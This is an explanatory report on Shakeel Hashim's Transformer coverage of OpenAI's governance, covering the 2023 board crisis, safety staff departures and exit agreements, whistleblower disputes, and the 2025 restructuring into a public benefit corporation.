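# Shakeel Hashim's coverage of OpenAI's governance crises and restructuring

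## Who Shakeel Hashim is and how OpenAI was governed

Shakeel Hashim is a London-based journalist who founded and edits Transformer, an online publication about the power and politics of advanced AI. Since May 2024, he and his colleagues have covered a long dispute over who governs OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. OpenAI began as a charity, and a charity's board still controls its business. The charity's purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as people across most tasks, benefits humanity. Hashim and his colleagues have repeatedly asked who could make the company stick to that purpose, whether employees who can speak freely, a nonprofit with real control, or the state officials who police charities.

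Hashim came to the subject from both journalism and advocacy. He worked as a journalist and editor at the Economist, the technology news site Protocol and the financial news service Finimize, according to Transformer's staff page. He was also head of communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and many of its members regard AI as a possible threat to human survival.

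### From a private summary to a newsroom

Transformer started as a private weekly email summarizing AI news, which Hashim sent for about a year to several hundred people in government, universities and nonprofits. In May 2024 he opened it to everyone with a launch post and four articles of his own, including a short one on the safety-minded staff who were leaving OpenAI and a long one on Meta's lobbyists. In the launch post, he said the publication would be "unashamedly opinionated", as the Economist is, and listed its opinions: AI is a very big deal, governments need to regulate it, and the powerful people and companies involved need more scrutiny.

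In *38.4*, an episode of the AI research podcast AXRP, Filan (2025) asked Hashim what he was trying to do. Hashim said that nobody can keep up with AI news, so he gives most stories a sentence and a link. He also wanted to publish arguments that insiders knew well but had never written up, and to report on things that people were only arguing about on social media, such as misleading claims about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill.

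He also said that people in the industry widely think AGI is possible and close, while most reporters treat the idea as marketing, or as an odd belief held by some interesting people. He thought some scepticism was justified, because technologists have often promised to change the world and failed. But he thought the AI researchers were sincere, and he saw good reasons to believe they would succeed. Reporters, he said, should at least take the possibility seriously and ask what would follow from it. This partly explains why he spends so much time on OpenAI's legal structure, since anyone who expects a company to build AGI within a few years will care far more about its board than about the board of an ordinary software firm.

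Transformer's official position is more guarded than its editor's. The publication says there is a "non-negligible chance" that society is close to developing AI that would radically reshape it, and that such AI could bring society-wide risks. It takes no position on how likely this is or when it might happen, and calls deep uncertainty the only correct response.

In 2025, about a year after the launch, Hashim announced on Transformer that the "(mostly) one-person" newsletter was becoming a team. Jasper Jackson joined from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism as managing editor. Celia Ford, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, became a reporter in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Jamie Condliffe took charge of a new section for outside opinion. Transformer later posted *We're hiring a policy reporter*, with applications closing in December 2025. Veronica Irwin now covers policy with a focus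 on Washington.

### Who pays for it

Transformer takes no advertising or sponsorship. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, the foundation that manages the giving of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Transformer's publisher and parent organisation is the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that trains reporters, places them in newsrooms and pays them while they are there. Coefficient Giving also supplied about $23.1 million of the $26.0 million that Tarbell received between 2022 and 2026, or 89%, according to Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a public database of AI safety grants. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave another 8%.

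Readers of Transformer's stories about OpenAI have some reason to care who funds it. Coefficient Giving, its main backer, funds a great deal of AI safety research and advocacy, so it has views on how a company like OpenAI ought to behave. In 2017, when it was called Open Philanthropy, it pledged $30 million to the OpenAI nonprofit, and its then head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Moskovitz and Tallinn were both early investors in Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI staff and is now OpenAI's closest rival. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* entry lists among Tarbell's 2025 donors Cullen O'Keefe, whose departure from OpenAI Hashim had reported the year before.

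Some in the press have criticised Tarbell's fellowships. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, reported for the news site Semafor that OpenAI had complained privately to NBC News about an article on the company's legal threats against nonprofits. OpenAI objected that a Tarbell fellow had written the piece and that the Future of Life Institute, one of the nonprofits in it, was a Tarbell donor, but it did not dispute the reporting. The institute provides about 1% of Tarbell's income by Manifund's count, but it was a party to the story, and NBC added a disclosure. Tani credited the fellows with real scoops, some of them critical of Anthropic too, but advised editors to think twice before taking in reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view.

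The conservative Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* also reviewed what the 2025 fellows had written and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent topics. The lack of a comparison group weakens this evidence, since AI reporters without Tarbell money also write about safety and regulation. Some other subjects on the Examiner's list, such as cheating and the energy use of data centres, are hardly effective altruist causes. These complaints are part of a larger political fight. Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" with Moskovitz among its backers.

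Neither Tani nor the Examiner mentions Transformer, but the worry applies to it too, and in one respect more strongly. Tarbell's executive director, Cillian Crosson, told Tani that a firewall separates the centre's funding from its fellows' work, and that the newsrooms hosting them have total autonomy. That is a substantial safeguard at NBC or Bloomberg, where an editor whom Tarbell does not pay decides what runs. Transformer has no such host, because Tarbell itself publishes it, and Hashim sits on Tarbell's leadership team.

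Downes, a Canadian writer on education and media, argued that Tarbell exercises influence when it picks the fellows, whatever happens afterwards. A foundation likewise exercises influence when it chooses to fund a publication whose editor has already published his opinions, even if it never edits the articles.

Transformer addresses potential conflicts of interest through disclosure and rules. In the launch post, Hashim disclosed his position at Tarbell, Open Philanthropy's funding, his old job in effective altruism and his past work advising AI safety organisations on communications. He wrote that neither funder had editorial control but that "the potential for bias is there". Under Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics*, last updated in September 2025, funders do not choose or review stories. Staff may not own shares in individual companies they cover, and a reporter whose spouse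 works for an AI company may not cover that company. Transformer gives anyone it criticises the claims in advance and a chance to respond.

Transformer's disclosure policy has gaps. It promises to disclose a funder's role in stories about that funder, which on a plain reading does not require any note about Anthropic's early investors in a story about OpenAI. Transformer also does not disclose friendships, in a field where many people know each other.

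Hashim's funders hardly matter when he quotes a contract or court filing, since anyone can check the document, but they matter more when he chooses which company to pursue or interprets what a document means. One article offers some evidence that Transformer is even-handed, though not enough to settle the question. In March 2026, its home page carried a piece by Ford on whether it would be good for Anthropic employees' new wealth to flow into nonprofits aligned with effective altruism, a subject closely connected to Transformer's own backers.

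### Briefings, articles and bylines

Most of what Transformer has published on OpenAI comes in one of two forms, which deserve different degrees of trust. The weekly briefing consists of many short items, most of which relay other outlets' reporting. The first public issue, from May 2024, is typical. In it, Hashim relayed other journalists' reporting that Apple was close to a deal to use ChatGPT on its phones, qualifying it with "reportedly". He also summarised a newspaper column in which two partners at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz complained that AI policy was leaving out "little tech", and added drily that the firm was not very little. For the item on Meta's lobbying, however, he had gone through disclosure filings himself and counted 30 lobbyists at seven firms, and he pointed to a separate article with the details. A briefing item about OpenAI may therefore rest on another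 outlet's sources or on Hashim's own work, and readers have to check which.

The separate articles contain more of the original reporting and argument. Transformer's archive shows that Hashim published two on consecutive days in November 2024, one on another safety researcher's resignation from OpenAI and one on emails that revealed early mistrust among OpenAI's co-founders of Sam Altman, now its chief executive. For stories like these, it matters that Transformer grants anonymity to sources who fear retaliation from an employer and warns them never to contact a reporter from a work device. Its sample wording for an unnamed source is "a former OpenAI employee".

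Hashim wrote nearly every piece in Transformer's first year, but others now write for it too. Its list of briefings names both Hashim and Lynette Bye on the issue of 9 May 2025, "Who will 'control' OpenAI?". Jackson, Ford and Irwin (2026) produced the briefing of 28 August 2026, *Think people hate AI now?*, without him. Sometimes one person signs part of an issue, as Hashim did with the opening essay of *AI populism's safety problem*. Colleagues also wrote some of the articles on OpenAI's restructuring, which turned its business into a more conventional company in October 2025. Hashim is responsible for those articles as editor, but the arguments are their writers' own, and Transformer says openly that its staff do not agree on everything.

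### OpenAI before the restructuring

Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. OpenAI says donors gave it about $130 million over the following years, far less than the computing power for large AI models would cost. In 2019 the nonprofit therefore created a subsidiary that could take investors' money and offer staff a financial stake.

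The company limited what investors could earn, an arrangement OpenAI called a capped-profit structure. The first backers could receive at most 100 times their stake, so a $10 million investment could return up to $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion within months and became the largest backer.

Investors got a claim on profits but no control. The nonprofit's board governed the company and chose its own members, so no investor could vote a director out. The directors owed their duty to the charitable purpose and, unlike the directors of OpenAI's present company, did not have to balance it against shareholders' interests. They could dismiss the chief executive, and they alone would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. That decision had financial consequences because Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI.

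On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the board's six members removed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. The four were Sutskever and three people from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. The other two members were Altman himself and Brockman. The four gave no examples, though Toner later offered a fuller account. People soon began betting on the reason, and the blog Astral Codex Ten concluded from one such prediction market that "why" questions make bad markets.

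The dismissal lasted five days. Brockman resigned in protest, and Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated Altman and then resigned. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed it too. Late on 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return. The board had the legal power to keep him out, but it gave in to pressure from employees and Microsoft, who had no vote. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats. D'Angelo kept his, and two new directors joined him: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.

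Tani describes the episode as a failed attempt by effective altruists to oust Altman. This has some basis, since Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and McCauley had sat on the board of the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, Hashim's former employer. But "effective altruist" describes Sutskever poorly, and Emmett Shear, interim chief executive for part of that week, said the board had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety. Still, readers who accept Tani's description will think Hashim had old friends on the losing side, and will read his coverage of the aftermath with that in mind.

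He returned to the employees' letter six months later, in the first public issue of Transformer. Eight people known for their concerns about AI safety had recently left OpenAI, and he noted that four of them did not appear to have signed the letter.

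## Safety staff departures and the agreements that restrained them

### The eight who left

Two of the eight, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company set up in 2023 to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. Both resigned in the week Transformer launched, and OpenAI then dissolved the team. Leopold Aschenbrenner, Pavel Izmailov and William Saunders had also worked on it. Daniel Kokotajlo and Cullen O'Keefe came from the company's governance staff. The eighth was very probably Ryan Lowe, a researcher who had worked closely with Leike. Hashim's first list, which he posted on X, had seven names and did not include Lowe. He counted eight in his article *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, published on 17 May 2024. According to Best of AI's summary of that article (2024), he compared the exits to those of 2021, when other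 safety-minded staff left, several of them to found Anthropic.

In Transformer, Hashim counted departing staff "known for their concerns about AI safety", whatever their job or reason for leaving. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reused Hashim's list of seven in *OpenAI: Exodus*, but replaced O'Keefe, who had worked on policy and law, with Lowe. The news site Vox also counted at least seven, according to The Decoder, including O'Keefe but not Lowe. The lists differ only over borderline names. Hashim also noted that OpenAI's head of nonprofit and strategic initiatives and its head of social impact had just left, but he did not add them to the total.

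The reasons for the departures varied more than the word "exodus" suggests. OpenAI had fired two of the eight. Sutskever said on leaving that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". Daily Maverick (2024) reported that he had already largely disappeared from public view after Altman's return and stopped coming to the office. By then, only Leike and Kokotajlo had said they resigned over OpenAI's handling of safety.

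Eight people is a small loss for a company of about 770, but few of those employees worked on the dangers of AGI. Mowshowitz put the Superalignment team at about 20 people, based on an interview Leike had given six months earlier. In August 2024, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that the staff working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to about 16. That is one former employee's estimate, but it is consistent with the further departures reported that summer. Hashim's briefings reported in May that Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, had left, and in June that Carroll Wainwright had. By August, John Schulman, another co-founder, had also left.

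### The missing signatures

Hashim was wise to write only that four of the eight "appear to not have signed" the employees' letter, because the public has never seen the final version. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Staffers Responsible for Safety Are Jumping Ship* compared the eight names with the fullest copy it could find, a version with 702 signatures that the New York Times had obtained. Five of the eight were missing, one more than Hashim counted.

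| Person | How they left | What they said about it | On the 702-name copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | Resigned, May 2024 | Confident in OpenAI's leadership | Yes |
| Jan Leike | Resigned, May 2024 | Safety had come second to products | No |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Resigned, April 2024 | Lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly | No |
| William Saunders | Resigned, February 2024 | "No comment" at first; in June, that OpenAI had not adequately addressed his concerns | No |
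| Cullen O'Keefe | Left, April 2024 | Took a post at the Institute for Law & AI | No |
| Ryan Lowe | Left by May 2024 | Had "a few projects in the oven" | Yes |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Fired, April 2024 | Blamed a memo he wrote about security | No |
| Pavel Izmailov | Fired, April 2024 | OpenAI alleged a leak | Yes |

About 738 people eventually signed, so 36 of the 68 employees missing from the copy added their names later. The shared document had also crashed, which slowed signing. The copy alone therefore doesn't show that O'Keefe or Saunders refused to sign.

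The pattern across the group is harder to dismiss, because five of Hashim's eight were missing from the copy of the letter, compared with about 9% of OpenAI's staff. By one outside tally, at least 28% of the staff missing from it had left by late September 2024, compared with about 5% of those who signed before the letter first leaked.

Even a definite refusal to sign would not prove that someone wanted Altman gone. Aschenbrenner did refuse, but in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* he says he agreed the board should resign and objected to details of the letter, including its failure to ask for an independent new board. Leike also publicly called on the directors to resign. Hashim's observation is decent evidence that safety staff were slower than their colleagues to rally behind Altman, but weak evidence of anything more specific.

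### How the exit agreement worked

Most of those who left said very little about why. Vox reporter Kelsey Piper reported one reason for this on the same day Hashim's article was published.

Many OpenAI employees earned more in profit participation units than in salary. A unit was a claim on a share of OpenAI's profits, and staff could turn it into cash only at a tender offer, a sale organised by the company. When they joined, staff signed papers requiring anyone who left to sign a "general release" within 60 days, or OpenAI would cancel their units, including vested ones, which they had already earned. Few new staff gave this requirement much thought. A general release is usually just a promise by each side not to sue the other.

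OpenAI gave departing staff a long contract that barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. They also had to keep the contract secret, and even admitting it existed would breach it. Anyone who refused to sign stood to lose all their vested units. Those who signed kept their units, but OpenAI could still exclude former staff from tender offers at its discretion.

Kokotajlo refused, and Mowshowitz reports that the equity he gave up amounted to 85% of his family's net worth. Few people will give up that much to be free to criticise a former employer, so the agreement was an effective restraint. It worked best on people who had been at OpenAI long enough to know a lot about the company and hold a lot of vested equity.

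### Who knew about it

Altman responded on X within a day. The forum post *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, a running log of that week's news, reproduces his message. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that the clause should not have been in any document. He apologised and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". He also said his team had been fixing the paperwork for about a month, and that any worried former employee could contact him.

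In his Transformer briefing of 24 May, Hashim wrote that "OpenAI execs seem to have feigned ignorance" of the practice, and that this was perhaps worse than the practice itself. He cited Piper's findings that Altman's signature was on a document giving OpenAI the power to take back equity, and that the chief operating officer, the chief strategy officer and the vice president of people had signed termination papers that drew on the clause.

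The evidence against those three is strong, because they signed the documents that threatened departing staff. Hashim quoted no denial from them, only one from Altman, against whom the evidence is weaker. Altman's signature shows that he approved the power, but chief executives sign many documents, and he may not have known how his staff were using this one. The word "feigned" is therefore slightly stronger than the documents support in his case, though Hashim did qualify it with "seem". Altman's other defence, that OpenAI never took anyone's equity, does not answer the complaint, because a threat can work without being carried out.

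After Piper's articles, OpenAI emailed former employees to say that it "has not cancelled, and will not cancel, any vested units". It also released them from their promise not to criticise the company, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". Hashim reported this as a climbdown but pointed to two gaps. One was the exception for mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to disparage the employee, so some people were still bound. They may well have been the more senior ones, since an employee needs some bargaining power to get such a promise.

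Hashim also noted that OpenAI had still not made clear whether former staff could take part in tender offers. Lawyers had at one point said that some could not. A former employee who is not allowed to sell a million dollars of units has nearly as much reason to keep quiet as one whose units might be cancelled.

### The promised computing power

In his resignation statement, Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. Outsiders could partly check the complaint about computing power, because in July 2023 OpenAI had publicly promised the Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years.

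Hashim relayed a report by Fortune that OpenAI never kept the promise. According to Fortune, OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests, even though its total budget never came close to 20%, and the problem got worse after the board tried to remove Altman. A member of the team told TechCrunch much the same.

The wording of OpenAI's pledge gave it a possible defence. The pledge covered only the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023 and set no yearly minimum, so a team ten months into a four-year plan could have received well under 20% without OpenAI having broken its word. But that defence depends on OpenAI providing the rest over the remaining three years, and it dissolved the team before then. Lawfare, a site about law and national security, noted that the pledge was not trivial for a company whose main expense is computing power, and concluded that the best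 explanation for the whole episode was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, disputed this. In a joint post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), they said OpenAI needed to "keep elevating" its safety work and was willing to delay releases until they met its safety bar. They did not explain what had happened to the 20%.

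A week later in Transformer, Hashim presented the view of Sara Hooker, an AI researcher then at Cohere, that dissolving the team was a good thing because "companies that succeed with safety build it into the development process". Her argument has some merit, since a separate team can let everyone else treat safety as somebody else's job, and OpenAI did say that it was spreading the work across its research groups.

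But Hooker's argument works better for today's products than for the problem Superalignment existed to solve. Engineers about to release a chatbot have good reason to stop it insulting customers, but much less reason to devote scarce computing power to controlling systems that nobody has built yet. That research needs computing power protected from product demands, which is roughly what the 20% was for. Leike was soon running a similar team at Anthropic.

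### What reached the board

For six months, the directors who fired Altman said almost nothing about their reasons. At the end of May 2024, Helen Toner, one of the four, gave her account on the podcast The TED AI Show. She said that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented events at the company and, "in some cases", lied outright. Fortune (2024) highlighted one of her examples, "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter".

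Hashim's article and briefing listed Toner's other charges. She said Altman had not told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. She said he had also given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, and had lied to other directors to get her off the board, which Hashim noted was consistent with earlier newspaper reports. According to Toner, executives had told the board that they could not trust Altman, and had accused him of "psychological abuse".

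Bret Taylor, the new chair, replied by citing a review by the law firm WilmerHale and a board committee, which concluded that the old board did not act out of concern about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and customers. Hashim commented that Taylor "didn't actually rebut anything she said", and he was right. Toner's complaint was about honesty, and the board could have fired Altman for lying to it without acting on any of the concerns Taylor listed. But Taylor's failure to rebut the charge does not prove it. Some of what Toner described, such as what Altman said privately to other directors, still rests mainly on her word and on unnamed sources.

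Hashim quoted Toner and Tasha McCauley, another of the four, who wrote in The Economist that they had come to believe that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". If a chief executive can withhold information from a board, the directors need to hear from other employees directly, and Aschenbrenner said that OpenAI punished him for going to the board.

In April 2024, Woo and Palazzolo of the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner and Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. In June, Aschenbrenner gave his own account on another podcast, and Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* described it in detail. He said he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's protections against foreign theft of its models were "egregiously insufficient", and had shared it with colleagues.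 After a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent the memo to a couple of board members, and then received a formal warning from HR. He said management was very unhappy that the board had started asking about security.

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner months later over a different document. He had sent notes on safety and security to outside researchers for comment, which he said was normal practice at OpenAI. The company objected to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He replied that OpenAI had already published a similar timetable. He said OpenAI told him it was firing him, rather than just warning him again, because of the earlier memo. A lawyer had also asked him whether he and the Superalignment team were loyal to the company.

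Transformer's headline simplifies this slightly, since even by Aschenbrenner's account the notes triggered the penalty and the memo made it worse. The article otherwise attributes the story clearly. It also notes that OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment, so readers have only a detailed account from Aschenbrenner, who has an obvious grievance, and an allegation of leaking with no details.

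### The call for whistleblower protection

In a letter published that same week, a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind warned about the risks of AI and asked for better protection for people who speak up. They said many of them feared retaliation. Kokotajlo was one of the organisers, and Saunders joined him.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the accompanying allegations thin. It pointed out that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer acknowledged that the exit agreements might explain why the group said so little.

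Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign an agreement restraining departing staff, claimed that a release in India had gone ahead without a safety board's approval. Hashim reported in Transformer that Microsoft soon admitted he was telling the truth, after the New York Times had published the company's denial. This was a single incident and nobody claimed it had hurt anyone, but it is the clearest case from these months of an insider telling the public something about OpenAI's safety procedures that a large company had denied.

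### The departures and dismissals of 2026

Safety leaders have continued to leave. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's work on readiness for AGI, left in October 2024, and Andrea Vallone, who led research on mental health, followed about a year later. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, announced in July 2026 that he was leaving. Gizmodo remarked that a head of safety at OpenAI seems to be "pretty much always leaving". Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* also covered the departures of Chloé Bakalar, reportedly the company's only dedicated ethicist, who had stayed less than a year, and Josh Achiam, who once led a team on OpenAI's mission. Few people have stayed in charge of safety at OpenAI long enough to build much authority, though turnover is high across the AI industry and the departures alone don't establish whether people left in protest or for a better job.

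On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and that talking to METR was his job.

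The dispute closely resembles Aschenbrenner's. In both cases, OpenAI said that safety staff had mishandled information, and the staff replied that they had shared it with people who had good reason to see it. A company needs rules about secrets, and a well-meaning researcher can break them. But when management alone decides what counts as sensitive, it can also use those rules to punish an unwelcome warning, and outsiders have trouble telling whether it has done so.

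Korbak, Wang and Balesni have argued their case in public. Under OpenAI's exit agreement of early 2024, doing so could have cost them all their vested equity. In a letter, they said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the firings had made people less willing to disagree openly about safety.

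## What nonprofit control means and how the restructuring changed it

A safety researcher's warning changes what OpenAI does only if it reaches someone with power over the company. When the leaders of the Superalignment team resigned, the nonprofit's board held that power, at least on paper. At the end of May 2024, in the Transformer issue that covered Toner's account of Altman's dismissal, Hashim relayed The Information's report that Altman was considering turning OpenAI into a "for-profit corporation". Some investors also wanted him to take equity. Altman dodged questions about governance at a conference that week, saying that he "probably shouldn't say too much more".

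### The plan to end the nonprofit's control

By September the idea was much firmer. *Sam Altman told OpenAI staff the company's non-profit corporate structure will change* (Hays, 2024), published in Fortune, reported that Altman had told staff at a company-wide meeting to expect a new structure, probably in 2025. Two weeks later Reuters reported that the nonprofit would keep a minority stake but lose control. In Transformer on 27 September, Hashim introduced this news with "more speculatively" and quoted Bret Taylor, the board's chair, who said the directors had discussed giving Altman equity but had decided nothing. Hashim also quoted Elon Musk, who said that converting a nonprofit into a for-profit "is illegal". His claim is too simple, since a charity can generally sell what it owns if the buyer pays full market value. Most of the later argument was about what OpenAI's nonprofit owned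 and whether it could be valued.

A week later OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. Hashim wrote in Transformer that the money would reportedly turn into debt unless OpenAI became a for-profit business within two years. He thought the conversion "could prove tricky", because the company would first have to buy out the nonprofit's assets. Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?*, published later that year, added that OpenAI would owe 9% interest if it missed the deadline.

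OpenAI (2024) made its public case for restructuring on 27 December in *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*. It said it had expected in 2019 to need about $10 billion to build AGI, but that major companies were now investing hundreds of billions in AI. Investors were willing to back OpenAI on that scale but wanted ordinary shares and "less structural bespokeness". OpenAI therefore planned to turn its business into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The PBC would "run and control" the business. The nonprofit would receive shares at a fair valuation and hire staff to do charitable work in health care, education and science.

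In his next issue of Transformer, on 3 January 2025, Hashim wrote that OpenAI was "impressively candid" about its motive, which was "to make investors happy". This is a fair summary of how OpenAI justified the new shares, though it leaves out OpenAI's claim that the mission needed the investors' money. The need for money explains why OpenAI wanted ordinary shares, but not why the nonprofit had to give up control. In May 2025 OpenAI kept the plan for ordinary shares but dropped the plan to end nonprofit control, which suggests that ending it had never been essential.

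### Former employees' objections

Some of the sharpest critics had worked at OpenAI. In October 2024 Hashim quoted Carroll Wainwright, who had left that year and called Altman "a danger to OpenAI's non-profit mission". The criticism became less personal and more useful after OpenAI published its plan. The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024) reports that Miles Brundage asked how OpenAI would divide voting rights. He feared that the business would become a "normal company" with a rich charity beside it. Hashim quoted his main point, that such a charity "is no substitute" for product decisions, such as those on prices and safety, that serve the original mission. Jan Leike found it "pretty disappointing" that OpenAI had replaced the goal of making AGI benefit everyone with ordinary charitable work.

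Brundage's point is hard to rebut. If OpenAI builds AGI, its effects on people will depend mostly on how the company designs, tests and sells it. A foundation with billions of dollars can fund a lot of medical research, but it cannot block the release of a dangerous model unless it has power over the company that made it.

In April 2025, former staff took the argument to the courts and the state authorities. Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*, reported that twelve of them wanted a say in Musk's case to stop the change. Later that month, more than 30 people sent an open letter, *Not for Private Gain* (2025), to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, counted nine former employees among them, while the Associated Press counted ten, including Page Hedley,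 a former OpenAI policy and ethics adviser who helped organise the letter.

The signatories' central argument is that OpenAI is trying to build AGI, "but building AGI is not its mission". Its charitable purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, so to justify a new structure, OpenAI would have to show that moving control from a charity to a for-profit company makes a good outcome more likely, not just that it would help the company build AGI. OpenAI's best answer is probably that a lab without money falls behind, and that a charity can't protect anyone by controlling a lab nobody uses. That is a serious argument for raising capital, but it does little to justify giving up control to do so.

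Hashim covered the letter on 25 April in Transformer's *I summarised the AI Action Plan comments for you*. He pointed out that it went further than earlier efforts because the signatories wanted the attorneys general to block the conversion, whatever price the nonprofit received. He also reported that OpenAI responded by "falsely claim[ing]" that some signatories worked for Anthropic.

### Three meanings of control

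On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced in *Evolving OpenAI's structure* (OpenAI, 2025) that the nonprofit would keep control after all. It said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. OpenAI would still turn the business into a PBC and remove the limits on investors' profits.

OpenAI did not say what it meant by "control". Lynette Bye took up the question four days later in Transformer's *Who will ‘control’ OpenAI?*. Hashim shares the byline on that issue, but the item on OpenAI is hers. The word can mean at least three things:

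- **A duty to the mission.** The people who run the business must, by law, put the mission ahead of profit.
- **The right to appoint and remove directors.** The nonprofit chooses who runs the business, and can dismiss them.
- **A majority of votes.** The nonprofit can outvote the other shareholders.

A majority of votes usually brings the right to choose directors, though a company can also grant that right separately to a shareholder with few votes. Neither power determines what the directors must do once they are in office. Bye presumed that OpenAI meant a majority of votes, and she cited a report by Wired that the nonprofit would be able to appoint and remove the PBC's directors. She then explained why that might not be enough:

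1. OpenAI's founders designed the old structure so that everything the business did legally had to serve the mission. Brockman has said that this is why they chose it over a PBC.
2. If the business strayed from the mission, the nonprofit's board was supposed to step in. If the board failed to, an attorney general could go to court.
3. The law requires a PBC to balance profit with its mission.
4. The nonprofit's votes would let it choose the PBC's directors, but would not free those directors from the duty to balance.

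The nonprofit could therefore win every vote and still have less control than before. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that opposed the restructuring, told Bye that choosing the directors of a PBC that then runs the business would not give the nonprofit meaningful control.

Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who also campaigned against the plan, made the same case in *Don't believe OpenAI's "nonprofit" spin*, a podcast episode from 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with roots in effective altruism. He said that the nonprofit had its "hand on the lever" under the old structure and could stop the business from releasing a profitable but dangerous model, but that under the new one it would only help choose who had that power.

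The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which OpenAI had already largely conceded. In its December post, OpenAI complained that the old structure "does not allow the Board to directly consider the interests" of investors, and presented the PBC as a fix. Garrison Lovely, in *OpenAI Restructuring*, a collection of his reporting, also wrote in May 2025 that OpenAI had admitted in a letter that the nonprofit's board would have much less power.

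But the critics sometimes overstated what a duty to balance would do. According to the 80,000 Hours episode, PBC directors by default "cannot legally prioritise public interest over profits". Delaware law in fact gives directors wide discretion over how they strike the balance, so a board that delayed a lucrative model for safety could probably defend its decision. The same discretion would also protect a board that released the model. The change matters most when directors would rather not put the mission first, because the old duty required them to, whereas an ordinary PBC only allows them to give it a lot of weight.

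Rose Chan Loui, who directs the nonprofit law programme at UCLA, told Bye that the nonprofit should have a majority of votes and contractual rights, perhaps to veto particular decisions or to govern future AGI technology. She also wanted contracts to limit some investors' rights, such as the right to sue if the company does not maximise their profit. A veto would give the nonprofit back some direct power over the business, and limits on lawsuits would make directors less afraid to put the mission first. Chan Loui was more hopeful about the new plan than Calvin was, but on 80,000 Hours' *Did OpenAI give up, or is this just a new trap?* she asked, "The words are great, but what's going to back that up?"

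OpenAI's reply to this kind of criticism is in the May announcement, where Altman wrote that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit that "oversees and controls the for-profit", that the PBC would have the same mission as the nonprofit, and that PBCs were now standard among AGI companies, including Anthropic and Musk's xAI. These points are true, but they don't address the change in the directors' duty, because a company can have the same mission as the nonprofit without being required to put it first. Anthropic and xAI also did not promise the public, as OpenAI did in 2015, that a charity would own what they built.

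In theory, the nonprofit's board could dismiss the company's leaders again, as it had in November 2023. But Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) called this extremely unlikely, because Altman now had the board "much more tightly under his control".

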